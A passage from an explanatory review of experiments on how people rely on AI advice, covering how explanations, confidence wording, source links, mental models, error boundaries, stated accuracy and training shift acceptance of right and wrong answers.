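People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models had information that would have helped. People were also less well calibrated than the models and generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. Someone used to a higher success rate would have expected more. All three models are also old, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones.

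A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Each question appeared in every style, so the longer explanations were not paired with better answers.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. They also suggest that models write long explanations because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

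Wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote that it was not sure and highest when it wrote that it was sure. To estimate what would happen if wording always matched the model's confidence, the researchers reanalyzed the results using only the cases where it did, such as "I am not sure" with a low-confidence answer. In those cases, both gaps were narrower than with the usual explanations for all three models. This is closer to a simulation than a test, because no participant used a system whose wording matched throughout.

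Better-matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they rejected the model's answer, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### More agreement or better judgement?

An explanation that makes people more confident in an answer should also make them more likely to follow it. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested two kinds of added detail. GPT-5.1 judged each car from its photos alone, from its specifications alone and from both together. All participants saw the overall verdict and, depending on their group, also saw the separate photo and specification verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

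| What people saw | Right decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict and explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All verdicts, each with an explanation | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of right decisions "appropriate reliance". This share rose from the first group to the last mainly because people agreed more with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Following right advice more often raised the share by 7.2 percentage points, while rejecting wrong advice less often lowered it by 2.1.

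The difference between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice was 12 points in the first group and 13 in the last, which suggests that they became little or no better at spotting errors.

The statistical tests support this reading, though not all the differences in the table are reliable. Explanations significantly increased the share of right decisions (*p* = 0.025, in a preplanned one-sided test), but separate verdicts did not (*p* = 0.074). The data showed no significant evidence that the two worked better together (*p* = 0.30).

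Separate verdicts made people significantly more likely to accept right advice (*p* = 0.004) and less likely to reject wrong advice (*p* = 0.04). Explanations also made them more likely to accept right advice (*p* = 0.007), but the drop in rejections of wrong advice was not significant (*p* = 0.52). The effect of explanations on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so these results do not show that explanations improved people's judgement.

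Showing people the separate photo and specification verdicts changed almost nothing when the two conflicted. When they matched, showing them made people follow right advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) but reject wrong advice less often (25%, down from 38%). People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants never learned which decisions were right, so they could not discover that the advice was no more accurate when the verdicts matched.

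Even the modest overall benefit of explanations may be unusual. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. Explanations could still have large effects that average out to near zero, if they help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found such a split among 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was correct about 73% of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the clinical reasons for it. The table shows the average probability students gave the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

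| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by about six points when the AI was right and lowered it by about five when the AI was wrong. The paper reports these sizes inconsistently, and its abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6 points. Because the AI was usually right, explanations improved accuracy by about three points overall.

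Most of the harm from wrong advice came from the advice itself. Students who had started with the right diagnosis gave it a probability of about 80% before they saw wrong advice. That fell to 36% if the advice came without an explanation and 21% if it came with one. Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate students would have to think the AI was to justify their changes of mind. When the AI was right, the figure was 84% without explanations and 88% with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. Explanations therefore made students treat the AI as more accurate whether it was right or wrong, although they already overestimated its accuracy without them.

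Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the aid's accuracy and on the cost of its errors. If explanations add *g* points when the aid is right and take away *l* points when it is wrong, they help on average when

accuracy × *g* > (1 − accuracy) × *l*.

Explanations do more good than harm if the AI is right more than 44% of the time, based on the figures in the table, or more than 52%, based on those in the abstract. If a point lost to wrong advice matters three times as much as a point gained from right advice, the thresholds rise to 70% and 76%, and this AI's accuracy of 73% lies between them. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident enough. They calculate that this would be better than always showing them, but they did not test it on students.

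### When does an explanation make an answer easier to check?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. Fok and Weld (2024), whom Mishra and colleagues cite, similarly argue that an explanation is most useful when it lets people confirm or reject the answer. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it to see whether it reaches the exit. The used-car explanations gave the AI's reasons but no new evidence about the car.

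Suppose a right decision is worth $1 more than a wrong one, the aid is right 75% of the time, and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking gains 25 cents on average, so it is worthwhile only if the effort costs less than that. An explanation that cuts the cost from 40 cents to 10 makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also convinces people that the aid is right 95% of the time, they will expect to gain only 5 cents by checking and may not bother.

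An explanation can also save time without making the answer easier to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether claims were true. One group had no help, another read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on those passages. Each group had 16 people, who each judged 20 claims.

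| | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Time per claim | not compared | 2.5 min | 1.0 min |

People with explanations were as accurate overall as those with the passages and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on claims that ChatGPT got wrong as on those it got right, which suggests that they rarely noticed a problem. Showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, or adding the passages to its explanation, reduced this over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone did.

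Links to sources may help because they lead to evidence that the model did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with links and some with both. The last column averages people's accuracy on right and wrong answers.

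| What came with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, so they improved people's judgement. However, when wrong answers came with both an explanation and sources, people agreed with them almost as often as when they came with neither. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, which explains why people who saw only the answer agreed more often when it was wrong.

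Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. The links were also mostly accurate and relevant. Bad links, or good ones that readers misinterpret, could make a wrong answer more convincing, as may have happened to the dermatology doctors who thought a source supported their assistant's mistake.

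A detailed explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The comparison rests on three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. For one of them, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could work out from those numbers that the share was about half, which they could not have done from a bare "yes".

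## Does understanding how a system works lead to better reliance on it?

Checking answers one by one takes effort, and most people in the experiment with source links never opened any of them. An operator who understood the system might know in advance which answers to check. That understanding would be part of the operator's mental model, or internal picture of the system, and how much a mental model helps depends on what it covers.

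### Knowing how it works and knowing when it fails

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which cover how and why it works. A ship's officer with a functional model of a collision-avoidance aid knows how to call up a recommendation and silence an alarm. An officer with a structural model also knows that the aid estimates each ship's course from a series of radar echoes.

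A functional model is often enough to predict what a system will do. In an example from Kulesza and colleagues, a novice who knows that a computer keeps typed text only after someone presses "save" can predict that switching it off before saving will lose work, without knowing anything about memory chips.

Operators also need to know when an aid will be wrong, and they may not know this even if they understand how it works. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats these two kinds of knowledge as separate. It uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an aid gets right and those it gets wrong.

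Knowing how an aid works can help a person predict its errors, but only if they make the right inference. Suppose a steel bridge in one harbour reflects radar and sets off false alarms from a ship's radar aid. The engineer who designed the aid knows exactly how it processes echoes but doesn't know about the problem at the bridge. A local pilot knows to doubt alarms near the bridge but not what causes them. The pilot will make the better decision there. In a harbour new to both, the engineer may do better, because someone who knows that the aid depends on echoes can suspect that any large steel structure will cause false alarms.

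### Should an explanation be simple or accurate?

Kulesza and colleagues examined how explanations shape structural models. They distinguished an explanation's soundness (whether each statement in it is true of the system) from its completeness (whether it describes the whole system). An explanation is less sound if it replaces the system's real method with a simpler one, and less complete if it describes the real method but leaves out some of the steps.

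Seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs picked for them by a music recommender. The recommender first found 15 listeners with similar tastes and chose artists from those listeners' favourites. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. Participants read explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. Every explanation included a full list of the song features the system could use, but the rest depended on the participant's group.

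| Explanation | How the system chose songs | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real decision trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence and an overview of the process |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the real method | Ten similar listeners and the system's confidence |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real decision trees | Five similar listeners |
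| Complete but unsound | A single song feature | All 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence and an overview of the process |

The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones. People with the sound and complete explanation had three of the four highest scores, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected the medium explanation to best balance information and effort, but most people who received it scored near the bottom.

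Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. Participants given either of the complete explanations named more of the features the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3). Those who saw the real decision trees asked for details or said they were unsure more often, an average of 7.0 times compared with 3.3. This effort helped little when the explanation was sound but incomplete, and participants given that explanation had some of the worst mental models.

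Oversimplified explanations also reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people whose explanation gave a single feature for each song. One of them could not understand why the system kept using loudness and nothing else. These ratings measured whether people thought the explanations were accurate and complete, not how much they trusted the recommendations.

Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. Each group had only four or five people, so one unusually attentive participant could change a group's result. The scoring also put some groups at a disadvantage. It counted as incorrect any statement that the system followed a single path through one decision tree, but the medium explanation showed the system working that way, so people who received it could lose marks for understanding it perfectly. Their low scores show that a simplified explanation can give people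 a false picture of the system, but not that they found the explanation hard to follow.

Even when given a complete explanation, people added details to it. Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person read the list of features several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. Kulesza and colleagues also describe a field study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted when office workers would be available. Its users often tried to fit contrary evidence into their mental model, which suggests that false beliefs may be hard to remove later.

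The music study cannot show whether a better mental model improves reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to follow the system. An earlier experiment by Kulesza and colleagues (2012) came closer. A human instructor explained how a recommender worked, and as participants' mental models improved, they became better at controlling its recommendations. According to *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), the explanation also made them more satisfied with the results. In the 2013 study, by contrast, people with better mental models were slightly less satisfied with their recommendations.

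Mistakes are easier to recognize in a music recommender's suggestions than in navigation advice at sea. Listeners know whether they like a song, so they can tell when the system is wrong and use their understanding of how it works to correct it. The officer has to judge a recommended turn before seeing the result.

### Learning an aid's error boundary

Bansal and colleagues studied that kind of decision directly. They define the error boundary as a function *f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), which is true if the aid's answer *h*(*x*) is right for case *x*. The operator's mental model is a function *m*(*x′*), which is true if the operator expects the aid to be right. Here *x′* is what the operator can see of the case, which may differ from what the aid uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking their tablets, while the aid has newer test results.

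An error boundary is simple if a short rule describes it. An aid that is wrong only about older patients with high blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that is also wrong about younger patients with low blood pressure. A boundary is random to the extent that the rule fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, for example if the aid is wrong about 90%, rather than all, of the patients the rule describes. Errors can also look random when the operator cannot see their cause. If an aid fails whenever one blood test is abnormal, a doctor who never sees that test will find no pattern.

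To test how people learn these boundaries, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Participants could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which neither earned nor lost money. Accepting therefore made money on average only for kinds of object that Marvin judged correctly more than 80% of the time. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so participants could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They saw the result of each decision and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

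One participant's record shows how this learning happened. Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. After an early loss, the participant stopped accepting its answers on small red circles but lost money several times on small blue ones. She learned to reject those too, then accepted a wrong answer on another small red circle. She applied the rule to small circles of either colour only after this mistake. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Her early rule was too narrow, but rejecting Marvin's answers on all small shapes would have been too broad. That rule would have avoided losses but given up the gains from right answers.

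Participants earned more when all of Marvin's errors fit one combination of features (such as red squares) than when they fit two (such as red squares and small circles). They tended to earn less when the objects had more features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

In other versions of the game, the researchers made Marvin's errors partly random. The last two columns below, calculated from the payoffs, show what a participant would gain or lose on average by accepting an answer.

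| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Average result of accepting when the rule fits | Average result of accepting otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every version, the best policy is to reject the answer if the object fits the rule and accept it otherwise. When Marvin made errors only on objects that fit the rule, the share of participants who chose the best action rose over time. When it also made errors on other objects, the share stayed close to 50%. Errors outside the rule make the rule both harder to spot and less useful to know. In the version with these errors, someone who knew the rule perfectly would gain an average of only 1 cent by accepting, so participants had less reason to accept any answer.

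These results show what people can learn under favourable conditions. Each version had 25 participants. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, but this may also have removed some who tried and failed. Participants had a free and safe alternative to accepting the advice, and they learned at once whether they had been right. An officer has no such alternative and may never learn whether a rejected recommendation was correct.

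Users also lose a lot by learning from experience when each mistake cancels the earnings from four correct decisions. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) suggests that developers measure how well a system performs on different groups of cases and tell users the results. It is still fairly unclear how best to learn or teach error boundaries, because little research has compared different patterns of AI errors (*Navigating AI Errors*, 2026).

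### When an update moves the errors

A person who has learned which cases an aid gets wrong may do worse after an update, even one that makes the aid more accurate. Suppose an aid called Marvin judges 100 objects and is wrong about 20 of them, all small circles. A participant who has learned this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20.

An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Marvin is now right about every small circle but wrong about ten large red squares that it used to get right. The participant has no reason to change a successful habit, so they keep rejecting its answers on small circles and accepting the rest. Seventy of the accepted answers are right and ten are wrong, so the participant earns $2.80 and loses $1.60, for a net gain of $1.20. Someone who learned the new boundary would earn $3.60, but they would have to lose money on some red squares first to learn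 it.

A different update could raise accuracy to 90% by correcting the aid's errors on ten of the small circles and adding no new ones. The participant would still earn $3.20 with the old habit, and could earn more after learning which small circles the aid now gets right. Both updates make the aid equally accurate, but only the first makes it risky for the participant to rely on what they already know about the aid.

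Bansal and colleagues measure this difference as backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It is 87.5% for the first update (70 of 80 cases) and 100% for the second. In a separate 2019 paper, they found that a more accurate but incompatible update can make the person and the AI perform worse together. They recommend that developers penalise errors on cases the old version got right during training, and argue that giving up a little of the AI's accuracy can be worthwhile if people can then use it better.

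That advice suits an aid whose users know it well. It matters less if they have not yet learned where the old version fails, or if the new version is so accurate that its few new errors do less harm than the old habits prevented. Operators also miss some of the benefit of a compatible update until they learn that they can trust the aid where it used to fail. For example, an officer whose aid no longer gives false alarms near the steel bridge may keep ignoring real alarms there.

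### When a reason makes people too trusting

Knowing why an aid makes mistakes can also lead people to rely on it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which people judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present. Participants trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the extra trust.

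Such an explanation can stop people from treating every mistake as a sign that the aid is useless. An officer who learns that heavy rain can cause false alarms has a reason to excuse them. This is an improvement if the aid is usually right. But the officer does not learn from the explanation how often rain causes false alarms, and could just as readily excuse the errors of an aid that is wrong half the time.

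The explanation would improve the officer's decisions if it led the officer to doubt alarms in heavy rain and follow them in clear weather. Researchers could test this by measuring reliance separately in each kind of weather.

Rismani and colleagues expected a better mental model to make people more careful. They cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The research found that drivers who understood the system's logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. To test whether this holds for AI writing assistants, Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people with little experience of such tools to write a job application letter in 15 to 20 minutes.

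Whenever a participant pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers programmed it to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Beforehand, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generated suggestions and how the system filtered them. In a short test afterwards, those who saw the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked.

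Participants who watched the longer video did not supervise the assistant better. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or gave the assistant instructions. But the longer-video group's letters contained more errors for their length, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. This group also accepted more faulty suggestions per word written (*p* < 0.05). Faulty suggestions made up a larger share of the ones they accepted, although that difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.084). Researchers who rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone found no significant difference between the groups.

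Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people trusted it too much. The group that saw it rated the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of ratings tested. They also suggest that these participants may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to the spelling. Most people in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, but some of the mistakes still got through.

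The result also needs repeating before anyone concludes that understanding does harm. The researchers had predicted the opposite, based on earlier work on other systems, and a pilot study with eight people fitted that prediction. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions accepted by people given the shorter explanation contained errors, compared with 11% for those given the longer one. The main experiment's analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests.

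Native language may also have affected the results. Sixteen of the 24 people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the longer one. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted. But finished letters also contain mistakes people type themselves, and native speakers may make fewer of those.

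The extra information in the longer video was also of little use for catching the errors. It covered how the assistant produced its suggestions, but the errors came from a separate step in which the researchers altered two suggestions at random. Participants could not work out which two from knowledge of language models. They had to read each suggestion carefully, whichever video they had seen. The experiment therefore shows that learning how a system works does not automatically make people more watchful. It leaves open whether such knowledge helps when it points to the cases where the system is likely to fail.

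### Understanding among railway signallers

Experienced operators have years to build a mental model of a system, which laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British railway signallers who had each used the same automated system for at least five years. The system sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which should go first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers rarely turn it off, but they often set a route themselves or stop the system from acting on one stretch of track.

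A researcher sat with each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. The signallers spent an average of 9% of the time intervening, ranging from 1% to 19%. They also rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system (ARS), such as "I trust ARS". Balfe and colleagues then compared signallers who intervened more with those who intervened less at the same workstation, where the trains and the timetable were nearly identical.

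Signallers who intervened less reported more trust in the system and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They did not differ from signallers who intervened more in how competent they thought the system was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real workplaces, where safety rules require automation to be reliable anyway.

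The data are too limited to support that ranking. The study compared eight people who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. The groups also differed significantly on statements about the system's feedback, predictability and reliability, and about their faith in it. The test statistics for the two statements about understanding were 2.9 and 2.8, while those for the other significant statements, including the one about trust, were between 2.3 and 2.5. With so few people, such small differences between the test statistics could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran 57 tests, comparing 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour. Nine results were significant, whereas about three would be expected by chance if there were no real differences.

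The system's perceived competence may have made no difference to how often signallers intervened only because they agreed about it. They all thought the system performed well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, so their answers could not explain why some intervened more than others. This shared view is itself a simple error boundary, and it probably affects all the signallers' decisions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers may learn which situations the system can handle and take control in the rest. The observations took place mostly when trains were running smoothly, so they offer little evidence of how signallers act on that knowledge.

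The link between understanding and intervention also doesn't show which causes which. Signallers who understand the system may feel less need to step in. But those who leave it alone also see more of its decisions work out, which could make them feel that they understand it. Some may just be more relaxed about both the system and the questionnaire. The statements measured how well signallers thought they understood the system, which may differ from how well they could predict its decisions. The researchers observed one signaller twice at the same workstation, with no disruption on either day. He intervened far more on one day than on the other, though his understanding can hardly have changed that much.

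Signallers who intervene less do not necessarily rely on the automation better. Balfe and colleagues treated interventions as disuse of the automation, but did not assess whether each one reduced delays. A signaller who understood the system perfectly might intervene often, each time just before it made a poor choice. A stronger study would ask signallers to predict which route the system will set, and check whether those who predict best intervene mainly when its choice would delay a train.

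## Can people be told or taught how far to trust a system?

The railway signallers had used their system for at least five years, but an operator with a new aid may have to decide on the first day whether to follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping people form accurate expectations of a system as one possible remedy for automation bias. Designers can state the aid's accuracy, mark its doubtful answers, let people practise with it, or make them think before they see its advice. Ideally, people would then follow wrong advice less often and right advice just as often, but many attempts raise or lower reliance on both kinds of advice.

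### Stated accuracy and experience

An AI often comes with a single accuracy figure from earlier tests. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how much such a figure affects people's trust. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people who had been on a speed date would want to see their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

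Some participants read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others read no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and used 40 dates on which all four agreed. After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before they saw the scores, participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate tended to switch to its answer more often than the others. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching at that stage, but only about 1% after participants saw the scores. Paying participants for correct answers made no significant difference.

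A second experiment, with 757 people, used a model that got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. After a perfect score, people who had read "90%" still switched more often than people who had read "60%". After a score of 55%, the stated figure no longer had a significant effect.

Yin and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the model, and the ratings followed a similar pattern. But the ratings and the rates of agreement and switching do not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, so they do not show whether people relied on the model appropriately. A single accuracy figure can at most help people decide whether to prefer the aid's judgement to their own in general. An exploratory analysis suggests that participants did make this comparison, because they trusted the model more if it had outscored them, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy.

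Trust might also depend on how the figure is worded, for example as "right 75% of the time" or "wrong 25% of the time." *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) varied this wording in a driving simulator. Its abstract mentions no effect of wording, but it reports that people using a more accurate automated car trusted it more and were less aware of what was happening around them.

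Even general information can raise trust. In the randomized survey experiment *Receiving Information on Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services*, staff who received basic information about these systems trusted them more. Whether this is an improvement depends on how good the systems are.

### Telling people how often alarms are right

In the mine-detection experiment reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 70 novices searched sonar images using an aid with two threshold settings. Before each block of trials, the researchers told one group whether the aid's false-alarm rate was 12% or 24%. The other group knew only that the setting could change.

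The informed group trusted the aid more (*p* = 0.040). The uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms, even though mines were no more common, while the informed group's willingness hardly changed. But knowing the rate did not significantly improve detection. Across both groups, people were right in 81% to 82% of trials with the aid and 84% in a later block without it.

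The information may have been hard to use. The 24% was the share of mine-free images that would set off a false alarm, but the script described it as a share of all trials. As printed, the script also linked the higher rate to fewer detected mines, but that setting detected more. The group also did not learn the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, which was 79% at the high setting and 87% at the low one. The researchers recommend testing this figure in future work.

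Schuler examined this in two experiments in which people tracked a target while looking for threats in images. An aid signalled whether it had found a threat. People could check the images themselves, but this took time away from tracking. For the first experiment, Schuler reanalysed data from 60 participants in a 2020 study by Du and colleagues, which compared three ways of describing the aid. The table shows the second half of the trials with the less accurate aid, when 54% of alarms and 92% of silences were correct.

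| Information shown | Acted on alarms without checking | Relied on silence without checking | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 30% | 49% | 265 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 31% | 36% | 256 |
| Predictive values | 17% | 85% | 278 |

People who saw the predictive values treated alarms and silences very differently, which was sensible because silences were far more likely to be right. The type of information significantly affected total scores and how much people relied on silence, but not how often they acted on alarms without checking.

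In the second experiment, one group of students received the aid's predictive values as percentages, another received them as frequencies, and a third received no information. Each group had 26 students, who saw the outcome of every trial. The aid was right 67% of the time when it raised an alarm and 75% of the time when it did not. In the third quarter of the trials, the two informed groups acted on 56% to 57% of alarms without checking, compared with 48% for the uninformed group. By the last quarter, all three groups were at 55% to 57%.

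The figures therefore seem to have helped students learn slightly faster what they would have learned from experience anyway. They did not significantly affect total scores or average rates of unchecked compliance and reliance on silence. The data for the group without figures came from an earlier experiment, which weakens the comparison.

Predictive values may have helped less here because alarms and silences were about equally trustworthy, so people had less reason to treat them differently. They could be more useful to a ship's officer, who rarely learns whether an alarm was right and so cannot easily estimate them from experience.

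### Marking the doubtful answers

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a warning on a particular answer can help operators distinguish some of the aid's wrong answers from its right ones. The warning might be a number, such as "60% confident", or hedged wording, such as "I am not sure". Such warnings will reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones if they appear more often with wrong answers.

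Suppose an aid answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. It attaches a warning to 20 of the 25 wrong answers and 15 of the 75 right ones, and each warning makes people 30 percentage points less likely to follow the answer. Reliance then falls by 24 points on wrong answers (80% of 30) and by 6 points on right ones (20% of 30). If the aid attached warnings to a random half of its answers, reliance on both right and wrong answers would fall by 15 points.

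Expressions of confidence can lead people to rely too much on a system. In the experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles, people rejected fewer wrong recommendations when a label described the aid as highly confident.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied less on language models that expressed uncertainty. But people may then rely less on right answers as well as wrong ones. Hedged wording is more useful when it matches the model's real confidence. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched in this way.

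*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used visual reasoning puzzles to measure separately how people responded to the AI's right and wrong answers. Some people saw the AI's predicted probabilities, and others saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Predicted probabilities | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 75.8% | 84.2% |
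| Recovered from wrong answers | 37.5% | 16.2% |

When people saw probabilities instead of explanations, they agreed with the AI's right answers about 8 percentage points less often and recovered from its wrong answers about 21 points more often. If "recovered" means that people found the right answer themselves, probabilities would lead to more right decisions than explanations when the AI was right less than about 72% of the time.

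These differences are only descriptive, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups that had the AI's help. Some of the gap may also exist because explanations made people too trusting, rather than because probabilities made them more careful.

### Practice with an aid that fails

People can also learn about an aid's mistakes by seeing them. In the Berlin life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early were less likely to follow its advice when it was later wrong. But this was the same aid in the same session, so the result does not show whether such caution lasts for weeks or carries over to a different system.

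A third speed-dating experiment suggests that people apply what they learn about a model's accuracy to new cases. The 1,042 participants used a model that was right about 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Everyone then saw the same predictions for 20 new dates, and 80% of those predictions were right. The better the model had done earlier, the more often people switched to its answers on the new dates. This did not necessarily make their reliance more appropriate, because the three models were now equally accurate.

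Feedback may work better when the aid's performance stays the same, as it did for the Tel Aviv quality inspectors, who learned to make better use of a good aid. In Bansal and colleagues' game, people also learned which kinds of object the aid misjudged, if the pattern was simple. Both groups practised on the kind of case they later judged.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether using explanations to debug an AI would train people to judge both its individual answers and its overall performance. The training did not make their estimates of its performance more accurate or their reliance on it more appropriate. One possible reason is that finding an error in one case does not reveal which other cases will go wrong.

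Experience in a job is also different from experience with an aid's errors. In the mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 81% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 25% when it was wrong, little better than the 20% for the least experienced radiologists. The trial of doctors trained in AI in Pakistan had no untrained group, so we cannot tell from it whether the training helped them resist wrong advice.

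### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of advice and makes a person think about the case. Medicine and aviation have long used similar methods, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Depending on the design, participants had to:

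- click a button to see the AI's suggestion;
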